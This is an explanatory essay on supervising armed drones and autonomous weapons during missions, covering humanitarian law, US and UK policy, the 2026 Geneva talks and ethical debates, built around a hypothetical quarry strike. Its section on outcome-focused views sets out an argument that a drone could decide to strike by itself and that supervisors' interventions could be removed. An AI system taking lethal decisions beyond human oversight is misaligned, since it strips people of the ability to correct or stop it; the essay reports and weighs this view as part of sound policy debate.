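# Moral guidance during missions: supervising military robots, drones and swarms

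## Guidance before, during and after a mission

Armed forces use uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry out part or all of a mission without a person steering them. Some carry only cameras, others carry weapons, and some of the armed ones can choose what to attack. Moral guidance means the instructions, limits and judgments about right and wrong that shape what such a system does during a mission. Militaries have established procedures for checking that a weapon is lawful before a mission and for investigating harm afterward. They have fewer procedures for the mission itself, and the main treaty rules that cover it date from 1977, when lawmakers could mostly count on a pilot or gunner to notice that something had changed.

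A hypothetical case shows the difference. An army sends an armed drone to destroy three ammunition trucks in a quarry outside a town. When the commander gives the order, there are soldiers but no civilians in the quarry. The flight takes 25 minutes. In the eighteenth minute, two families fleeing the town on a tractor stop beside the trucks to rest.

By then the army has finished its checks. Months or years earlier its lawyers reviewed whether it could lawfully use this type of drone, and that morning the commander judged this attack acceptable. If the drone strikes, an investigation may follow to establish who knew what, whether anyone broke the law and which orders need to change. The Pentagon announced one in 2026 after a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military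 Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Neither the earlier checks nor a later investigation can help the families in the quarry. Their safety depends on whether a person or a system notices the tractor, recognizes what it means and can still stop the attack in the seven minutes that remain.

The facts can also change without anyone arriving. A fighter who throws down his weapon and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, and recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in context. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports this example from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. Changes during a mission can also matter when the system is unarmed. A surveillance drone that follows the trucks may end up filming the inside of a family's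 courtyard, or feeding pictures to somebody else's strike.

### Who chooses the target, and who is still watching

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Flying without a crew does not make a drone autonomous, since a remote operator may make every decision about force. Artificial intelligence is not the deciding factor either, because some autonomous weapons work without it. A drone is acting as an autonomous weapon if a commander tells it to patrol a valley and attack any military truck it finds, but not if a person has picked out the trucks it will attack, even if it flies the whole route by itself.

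People who write about these weapons often speak of a decision loop. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon can select and attack targets while someone watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. The first two terms correspond roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous" weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

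These labels sort weapons mainly by who selects the target, and they can mislead about who is watching afterwards. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. An operator selects a target and launches the missile, which then guides itself to the target. A person was in the loop, but nobody may be watching when the tractor turns into the quarry. A supervised autonomous weapon might serve the families better, even though it sounds less human, provided that its supervisor sees what its camera sees.

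That person is the *supervisor*, who watches one or more systems during a mission and can direct or stop them. People and machines form a *human-machine team* when they work together over time towards one objective and tasks can move between them. The drone might fly the route alone, refer a doubtful vehicle to the supervisor for identification, and resume its search once it has an answer. Sharing work in this way does not by itself make the machine responsible.

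*Meaningful human control* is control in which people have the time, information and means, all three together, to make the moral decisions themselves. A supervisor who sees the tractor but has lost the radio link has no means to act. If the stop button works but the supervisor sees only three red dots on a map, there is too little information to decide whether to press it. As Just Security notes, states have not agreed on the phrase, and alternatives include "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment". The choice matters because a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas "control" suggests something that continues after launch.

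### What the law asks at each moment

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only military targets. *Proportionality* is the duty to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain expected. Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to make sure that a target is military. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, these principles require human judgement. Whether a machine could ever supply that judgement is a separate dispute.

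Judgments about proportionality go out of date faster than those about the other duties, because they compare expected harm with expected gain, and both can change while the drone is in the air. The families' arrival raises the expected harm. If the families never come but two of the three trucks drive away, the expected harm is still that to the shepherd, whom the commander had already taken into account, but the expected gain is smaller. An attack that was proportionate at launch may then no longer be.

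Most of the detailed duties are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. The United Kingdom is a party. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts some of the protocol's rules and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Article 36 applies before a weapon is used. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can ask whether the drone's sensors can distinguish a truck from a tractor and whether a crew can call the drone back, and they can attach conditions to its use. But they are judging a type of weapon in the uses the army expects, so they cannot know about the quarry.

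Article 57 follows the order of an operation. It begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. This duty continues after launch, and because "military operations" include more than attacks, it arguably covers an unarmed drone that scouts for a strike. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect excessive harm. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

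Other provisions apply once the harm has happened. Under Article 87, states must require their commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the clearest legal basis for guidance during a mission, but it applies only if something *becomes apparent*. Unlike the planning duties, it doesn't name who is bound by it, so it is unclear to whom the fact must become apparent. For the tractor to become apparent in time, a sensor or a person has to observe the quarry after launch, someone or something has to recognise that two families change the answer, and a command to stop has to reach the drone before it strikes. If nothing and no one is observing, the condition is never met, and the army would not have breached Article 57(2)(b), read alone.

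An army could hardly rely on that reading, because it would reward commanders for not watching. The duty of constant care and the planner's duty to choose suitable means both count against it. A commander who sent a drone without a camera link when one with a link was available has to justify that choice, even if nobody could have done anything by the eighteenth minute.

The law permits artillery even though nobody can recall a shell. Feasible precautions are those that are practicable in the circumstances, and once a shell is in flight there may be none left. This is reasonable for a shell because so little can change before it lands. Suppose a shell flies for 30 seconds to coordinates the gunner chose, while an autonomous weapon searches a valley for two hours. The facts have far more time to change during the search, and the commander does not know in advance which stretch of road will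 matter. The more freedom a weapon has in time, place and choice of target, the less the commander can settle at launch, and the more depends on somebody or something keeping watch.

One response is to restrict that freedom. The ICRC proposes limits on the targets that autonomous weapons may attack, the area in which they operate and how long they stay active, as well as an effective way to deactivate them, Al Bayan reported. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting the weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature wherever it is, whereas a farmhouse occupied by soldiers can stop being a military objective when they leave. With this restriction, the machine would avoid many judgments during a mission, but it would still have to make the one in the quarry, where the trucks are still military and the problem is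 who has stopped next to them.

### What current policy asks in the United States

The central US text on autonomy in weapons is the 2023 Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that the word is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. A careful decision about when, where and why to use the weapon can count as human judgment, even without manual control, and a commander can make that decision entirely before launch.

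Other parts of the directive come closer to guidance during the mission. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get an operator's further input before continuing. The operator's interface must also be easy for trained people to understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

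Whether this helps in the quarry depends on which constraints the commander specified. If they included "no civilians near the trucks", and the drone can detect people, the tractor should trigger a halt or a question. If they were only a time window and a box on a map, the drone is within both, so nothing prompts it to halt or ask.

The directive does not require a supervisor for every autonomous weapon. The department treats operator-supervised weapons, which must let their operators intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, as only one kind of autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review each time. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for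 urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so limits on the surveillance drone over the courtyard have to come from another source.

This text may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September. No new version has appeared publicly, though one may exist, and the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the current one, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption and remove bureaucracy, but it also requires that AI for national security be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and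 outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to a definition of guidance during a mission.

The American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", NDTV reported. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be right, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine a possible future. But if monitoring becomes the main human task, any moral guidance people give during a mission will have to come through it.

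Some in Congress want firmer terms. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would spell out what human judgment requires, as Liang (2026) described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, record how they select targets, and give controllers adequate monitoring data. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses could be the most useful part, because investigations normally start from harm. If a supervisor stops the strike on the quarry, there is no harm to investigate, and the next crew will miss the lesson unless someone writes it down. The bill was not law when Liang wrote, and its prospects were uncertain.

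The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI for work such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Monitoring a system over its service life also differs from supervising a single flight. Still, a supervisor needs data links, displays and staffing that the project team has to plan for, and a team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system is unlikely to have planned for them.

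### What current policy asks in the United Kingdom

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that selects its own targets therefore need not count as "fully autonomous" under this definition if the human involvement suits the context and people remain responsible and accountable for the weapon.

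In 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, showed how broadly the wording might be interpreted. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that he said, after a drone industry summit in Riga, that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must have "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries will not care about keeping one in. He insisted that this was consistent with government policy, and pointed to existing British missiles that fly forward, identify targets and strike them. A year earlier Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, had told Parliament that compliance with humanitarian law was "absolutely essential" as the forces adopt more AI-enabled weapons, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

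Carns may well be right about consistency. But if the policy can count a human who approved the launch and then looked away as appropriately involved, it provides no guidance once the tractor appears. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection. In February 2026 the government opened a review of how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, so the wording could change in Britain too.

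### What the states agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work since 2016. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the group carried into its last year, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The chair's revision of March 2026 specified that this means intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks". Under this wording, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has set its limits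 beforehand.

Delegations found it harder to agree on wording about control. During the March session the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations rejected as too weak. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and that the report included a set of elements for a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal nature open.

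Despite the consensus, Turkey placed on record its understanding that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new standards beyond existing law, and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, as another United Nations transcript shows. Existing law does require constant care, and Turkey's statement does not change that duty. Constant care differs in practice from constant direct control, because a supervisor can take care of a mission without steering the drone, by setting limits for it, watching the area and staying ready to stop it. Turkey's reading is compatible with all of that. Constant care is harder to reconcile with a launch after which nobody pays any attention, at least where attention was feasible.

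The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The opponents held that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to Al Bayan. Both outlets drew on Reuters.

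States reached the compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. They will spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and the expert group will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the General Assembly a month before. Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate, as Human Rights Watch's *Global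 Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out before the meeting.

A new international rule is therefore unlikely before 2028, while reports of autonomous attacks already come from the war in Ukraine. Even a strong treaty would leave armies with much of the practical problem. It might ban some weapons and oblige states to keep others under human control, but armies would still have to work out how a particular crew can notice a tractor.

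Whether guidance can be part of the operation is therefore as much a practical question as a legal one. In the quarry, someone would have had to consider before launch that civilians might pass, and give the drone an instruction for that case. The drone would need to be able to detect people, alert a supervisor and hold its fire while waiting for a reply. The supervisor would need enough attention to spare, which depends on how many other drones that person is watching. If the radio link failed, the drone would need a safe fallback. The army would also have to test all this before relying on it, and decide who is responsible if the drone strikes anyway.

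## Which decisions are moral, and whether a machine may make them

An army can prepare for a case like the tractor only if someone works out beforehand where in the mission a moral decision may arise. TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the country's defence ministry, has published a method for this. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety, privacy or freedom. The effect may come later, through someone else's action, and the decision may be to hold back or to pass the matter on. If software on a surveillance drone labels a pickup truck hostile and another crew destroys the truck an hour later, the labelling was part of a moral decision, even though the drone carried no weapon.

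By this definition, almost every part of a mission involves moral decisions. Even a camera drone's altitude affects how much it films through people's windows. TNO's method, *moral risk analysis*, narrows the search to the points where values conflict.

### Finding the moral decisions in a mission

The analysts first work with people who know the job to describe how the mission normally runs, including who decides what, when, with what information and under how much time pressure. Then they write what-if scenarios for how it could go differently. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, offers a useful starting list that includes surrenders, the arrival of civilians, a wounded combatant and a situation that nobody anticipated. Nobody can write a scenario for that last case, so the method will always miss something.

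Next they list the values at stake and go through each scenario, marking the points where protecting one value costs another. In TNO's example, a robot that searches a house for signs of terrorism gives up the residents' privacy for the safety of the community. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians should all take part, and they need to be immersed in the scenario, through a step-by-step walkthrough or virtual reality, to appreciate what each choice costs. (TNO tried this with eight soldiers and a simulated robot.)

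For the quarry mission, the result might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| What happens | What is in conflict | Who could decide, and what they know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planned route crosses the town at low altitude | A clearer picture against residents' privacy | The mission planner, who has a map and knows what the camera can see | Hours, before launch |
| Two families stop beside the trucks | Their lives against the lives of soldiers whom the ammunition may kill | The supervisor, who has the camera picture | Seven minutes |
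| Two of the three trucks drive away | The shepherd's safety against a smaller military gain | The supervisor, who sees the trucks leave but may not know how much the third one matters | A few minutes |
| A guard drops his rifle and raises his hands | His life against the destruction of the trucks | The supervisor, if the picture is sharp enough to show the gesture | Seconds |

The table is most useful where the last two columns don't fit the decision. A supervisor who sees two trucks leave needs to know what the commander hoped to gain, which could be included in the briefing in one sentence. The surrender is harder to handle. If the supervisor cannot react within seconds, the army has to decide before launch what the drone should do when someone raises his hands, or not send it where people are likely to surrender.

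A good moral risk analysis identifies conflicts, but an officer still has to resolve them. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. Each choice shifts the danger among the soldiers, any families inside and whomever the fighters attack next, and the duties of distinction and proportionality give little help.

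### From carrying out a decision to making one

TNO's researchers want people to make every moral decision in a human-machine team, though machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. It can be hard to tell carrying out a decision from making one, as three naval weapons illustrate. A guided torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits a ship, because people made that decision before launching it. An intelligent naval mine explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that a ship makes. People have chosen the signature, and the mine responds to whatever matches it. An uncrewed vessel might have orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat. Its software then makes much of the decision at sea, by determining what counts as a threat.

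Van Diggelen and colleagues draw no clear line between these cases and leave experts to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders. That freedom is a matter of degree, and a navy can change it by rewording the order. If, to invent an example, the navy replaced "threat" with "any boat that approaches at more than 30 knots and ignores two radio warnings", the vessel would have about as little to interpret as the mine. People would then have made the decision, but they might have made it badly, because the rule also covers a fishing boat with a broken radio that is rushing a sick man to port.

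Some existing weapons fall near the middle of this range. With the Brimstone missile, for example, soldiers choose the area and the kind of target, and the missile selects and attacks an individual tank or other vehicle there. The missiles also communicate with one another so that two of them don't attack the same target, according to the analyst Justin Bronk in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*.

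Informed people disagree about how autonomous one Russian drone was. In July 2026 it exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the area, but its onboard AI reportedly selected the object to attack, and it had no components for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on such weapons, is not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous. He said in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that people had decided it would attack gas cylinders and had chosen which service station to point it at.

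Moffett and Sparrow mostly agree about what the drone did, but they disagree about how much of the decision remained once people had chosen the target category and the place. Moffett says that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. If so, the people who chose that category are at fault, wherever the drone falls on the range.

Placing a weapon on the range shows who made the decision, but not whether they knew enough to make it. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2023, Christian Enemark illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then crashes into the source. It has a time limit, a geographical boundary and only one kind of target, so it has very little to interpret. Yet it apparently does not deactivate itself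 if people unexpectedly come close to the radar. If the families had stopped their tractor beside a radar station, a Harpy attacking it would have killed them while correctly carrying out a human decision.

### Whether machines would do less wrong

The usual case for letting machines make moral decisions rests on outcomes. Soldiers have often failed to spare civilians, and many atrocities are driven by fear and anger, which machines don't feel. If a machine could therefore distinguish civilians from fighters more reliably, states would seem to owe that improvement to the people they might otherwise harm. Enemark finds this argument intuitively appealing but rejects its conclusion. It still has defenders. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* mentions one, a roboticist who holds that robots kill more discriminately than scared soldiers.

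A machine's lack of fear and anger does not mean it will commit fewer wrongs, since it can still mistake a tractor for a truck. Tamkin reports in *Deep Dive* that Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz also point out that people have long associated systematic killing with some of the darkest episodes in history. Some atrocities come from rage, but others have been orderly, and removing emotion does nothing to prevent those.

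Enemark also worries that defenders of autonomous weapons usually compare them with how badly people have behaved, not with how well people could behave with better training. By that standard, worse machines would become acceptable if human conduct got worse.

Enemark's strongest reply on outcomes is that machines could increase the total amount of violence. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews wrongly kill civilians in 5 of every 100 strikes and machines do so in 2. Over 1,000 strikes, the crews would wrongly kill civilians in 50 and the machines in 20. But if the machines are so fast and cheap that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, they would do so in 60. The machines lose their advantage once they carry out two and a half times as many strikes as the crews, which is the ratio of the two error rates. Enemark particularly fears that machines could speed up attack and defence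 until people no longer understand what is happening, so that conflicts escalate quickly. Such escalation would add deaths that this calculation leaves out.

Some evidence about speed exists, mostly from software that proposes targets to people. An Israeli intelligence source described the army's use of such software in Gaza as a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality, according to Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*. Very heavy bombs and a policy that let relatively junior officers order attacks also contributed, according to the same article, so it cannot show how much of the killing was due to the software. It does show that faster targeting is not necessarily more careful. Not everyone expects more violence, and Arandjelović argues in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’* that military AI may be good for peace in the long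 run. Enemark concedes that claims about future outcomes are difficult to substantiate, and this applies to his own.

An advocate of machine decisions can also reply that the total matters when a state decides whether to buy the weapons, but much less once a drone is in the air. By the eighteenth minute, the families' chances depend on who or what will judge this one case best. If the drone recognises resting families more reliably than a tired supervisor, it seems perverse to insist on the supervisor. But an army that reasons this way on every mission will end up with the general policy that Enemark fears.

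### What Enemark thinks only people can do

Enemark also argues that AI is incapable of moral agency, so handing it the decision would be wrong even if the results were good. Much of this argument rests on *contextual judgment*. A camera can detect something with the size and shape of a rifle, but a moral decision also requires judging who is carrying it and why. That person may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. The machine measures physical properties that only partly match the moral ones they stand in for.

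This argument was more persuasive in 2023, when Enemark had narrow systems in mind. General-purpose AI models can now describe a scene and give reasons for what the people in it may be doing, although a drone may lack the computing power or the radio link to use one. Enemark could answer that human judgment draws on lived experience as well as learned ideas, and that a good description cannot replace that experience. The difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should settle the question for the families, who need the right answer whoever gives it.

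Enemark's argument is stronger on proportionality. Someone has to weigh a human life against, say, a truckload of ammunition, and the two have no common measure. A machine can compare them only after someone has assigned a number to each. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed coding moral weights into machines, but people would still have to choose the weights, and they would do so before anyone had seen the quarry. Commanders have no common measure either, but they can at least explain their decisions to others, who can contest them. Enemark thinks this openness to dispute is part of ethics, and that reducing ethics to calculation would remove it.

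Enemark also argues that doing right sometimes means breaking a rule. Soldiers have disobeyed orders, and even betrayed leaders, for a greater good. One could reply that soldiers also break rules for bad reasons, and that a machine that never broke a rule would never go on a rampage in a village. But that machine would also obey a wicked order unless its designers had foreseen and blocked it, so armies that replace soldiers with machines lose the possibility that someone will refuse.

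Mercy is the opposite case, because the rules allow an attack and a person holds back. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is washing his shirt in a stream, but may decide not to. The man would also survive if designers instructed a machine to spare more people than the law requires, but Enemark thinks something would still be missing, because nobody would have shown compassion. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that a machine might enforce the law but could hardly show mercy. This is a serious loss for the character of the people who fight. It is a weaker reason to leave life-and-death decisions to people, because soldiers cannot be counted on for mercy, whereas a machine would follow an order to spare people every time.

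### Objections that better machines would not answer

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that the outcome-focused case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than most critics have acknowledged. He still objects that people owe their enemies respect as human beings, even in war, and that leaving the killing to a machine fails to show it. He concedes that this objection is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use, much depends on what people conventionally regard as respectful. He concludes that the argument is weaker than some critics have supposed but still sufficient to justify a prohibition.

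A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that people already accept. A gunner who fires at a map reference has no personal relation with the people there either. The reply also argues that using an autonomous weapon is consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, similarly finds that the leading arguments from human dignity do not show that killing by machine must violate that dignity.

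Sparrow still worries about machines choosing targets, but some machines concern him more than others. In the Jacobin interview he said he found it hard to worry about a modern anti-tank mine, which can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He is much more troubled by the idea of something like a general AI model choosing whom to attack. He expects armies to hand more and more targeting decisions to machines unless people act together to stop it.

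Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that researchers and officials put too much effort into making weapons comply with the law, because lawful acts are not always ethical. In her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, she says she would rather people asked whether their present conduct is leading to a more violent future. For Schwarz, no feature of a weapon can supply responsibility, because responsibility is a relation between people in which those who use force answer to everyone it affects and regard them as human beings, not data points.

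Her objection also applies to moral guidance. A drone that reliably spares families may be easier for a government to buy, defend in public and use often. The best answer is that armies are already using these weapons, and that people near a target are better off if somebody can call off the strike. That justifies guidance for a mission that is going ahead, but it doesn't show that the mission or the drone was a good idea.

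### What each view allows in the eighteenth minute

With the tractor beside the trucks and seven minutes left, the outcome-focused view would allow the drone to decide for itself whether to strike if tests had shown that it does less wrong than people in such cases. On this view, the supervisor would have no special right to the decision, and if supervisors' interventions tended to make matters worse, that would be a reason not to let them intervene.

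Sparrow's position depends on what the commander told the drone to do. If the drone was told to patrol the valley and pick its own targets, Sparrow's call for a ban applies, and having a person only watch would not remove his objection. If the commander picked out the three trucks, the drone is hardly autonomous by the reasoning Sparrow applied to Zaporizhzhia. Schwarz offers no rule for the eighteenth minute, but her account of responsibility implies that somebody must see the families as people and be free to call off the strike even if a lawyer would allow it.

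Enemark would let the drone fly, navigate and point out the tractor, while a person decides whether the attack goes ahead. Depending on the circumstances, that person might have to approve the attack or might have a chance to veto it. TNO's researchers also give the decision to people, but while Enemark rejects the idea of a machine as a moral agent, they are more open to a machine that does some moral reasoning. It could, for instance, recognise that a situation is morally sensitive and hand it to the supervisor. They also suggest that if a machine's values all came from people, its decisions might count as indirectly under human control.

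On TNO's definition, holding fire is also a moral decision, because soldiers may die from the ammunition that the drone does not destroy. On a strict reading, the drone would therefore be forbidden to stop by itself. The army can avoid this problem by deciding in advance, with an order such as "hold fire if anyone comes within 200 metres of the trucks" (again an invented figure). The drone would then be carrying out a human decision when it stopped. The army also has good reason to make such orders generous, since it can usually send another drone after a mistaken halt but cannot undo a mistaken strike.

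## Writing guidance before launch that holds during the mission

When an army orders a drone to hold fire if anyone comes within 200 metres of the trucks, it is using *prior control*, which means that people make the decision before the situation arises. Under *real-time control*, they make it as the situation arises or just before. Prior control gives people more time. A commander can spend an afternoon choosing the distance and consult a lawyer, whereas a supervisor who sees the tractor has seven minutes at most. But the commander has to guess what the quarry will look like, while the supervisor can see it. For these reasons, van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and to keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

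The soldiers who tried TNO's simulated robot gave another reason to decide in advance. They valued control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions one by one. Sometimes people also can't make decisions during the mission. A robot under water may have no radio link, an enemy may jam the signal, a crew may need radio silence to stay hidden, or a cyberattack may be over before anyone has read the alert.

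### What the planner has to foresee

A supervisor needs situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what is happening now, including who could be harmed. Someone who writes instructions hours earlier must be able to foresee the morally important situations the machine may meet. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) calls this ability *anticipatory awareness*. The planner has to imagine events that have not begun, which goes beyond predicting where a moving truck will be in a minute.

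In their example, a planner at a base tells a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, along a route that avoids the sacred buildings. The planner controls the drone throughout, without giving it further instructions, if the village is as the planner pictured it. But if the drone meets a funeral procession, which its instructions don't cover, the planner's picture was wrong and the planner may have lost meaningful control.

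This makes control depend partly on luck. Suppose two planners write the same order for the same village on successive days, and the funeral takes place on the second day. The first planner had meaningful control and the second may not have, although both knew and did the same things. An army needs a standard it can apply before launch. It could ask whether the planner searched hard enough for what might happen, given how predictable the place is. Van Diggelen and colleagues think anticipatory awareness is nearly impossible in a very unpredictable place, and they concede that researchers understand it far less well than situation awareness.

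### A directive that a commander signs in advance

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to tell doctors which treatments, such as tube feeding, to withhold once the patient can no longer decide. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a similar *advance control directive* for machines that will operate where people cannot intervene.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and simulation specialists. Together they would simulate the mission at a pace that lets people judge each decision, slowing down a cyber defence that acts too fast to follow and speeding up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. They would use these trials to write down what the machine may do and what should trigger each action. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive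 and hand over a record once contact resumed.

Devitt leaves the details to each state but suggests what a directive should contain. The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, and the missions it may carry out. It would set out the legal framework and the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people in command. Finally, it would cover safety procedures, the recovery of a damaged machine and the records investigators will need.

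Commanders would also answer for what the machine fails to do. Devitt imagines an uncrewed vessel that comes near a stranded boat full of civilians and could help only by revealing its position. A commander who leaves this case out of the directive has in effect decided that the vessel will not help.

The commander who prepares and signs the directive must know the system intimately. More senior commanders need only a summary of the main decision points, though Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for sending the machine. As with consent in medicine, a signature means little unless the signer is well informed. If the staff hid the fact that a drone often fails to detect people in shadow, the commander would be approving a drone they believed was more capable than it is.

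A directive covers a specified period without human contact, so it presumably lapses when that period ends. An army would be wise to make it lapse earlier if the facts behind it change. For example, a directive for a valley that civilians have left should lapse if they return, provided the machine can detect their return.

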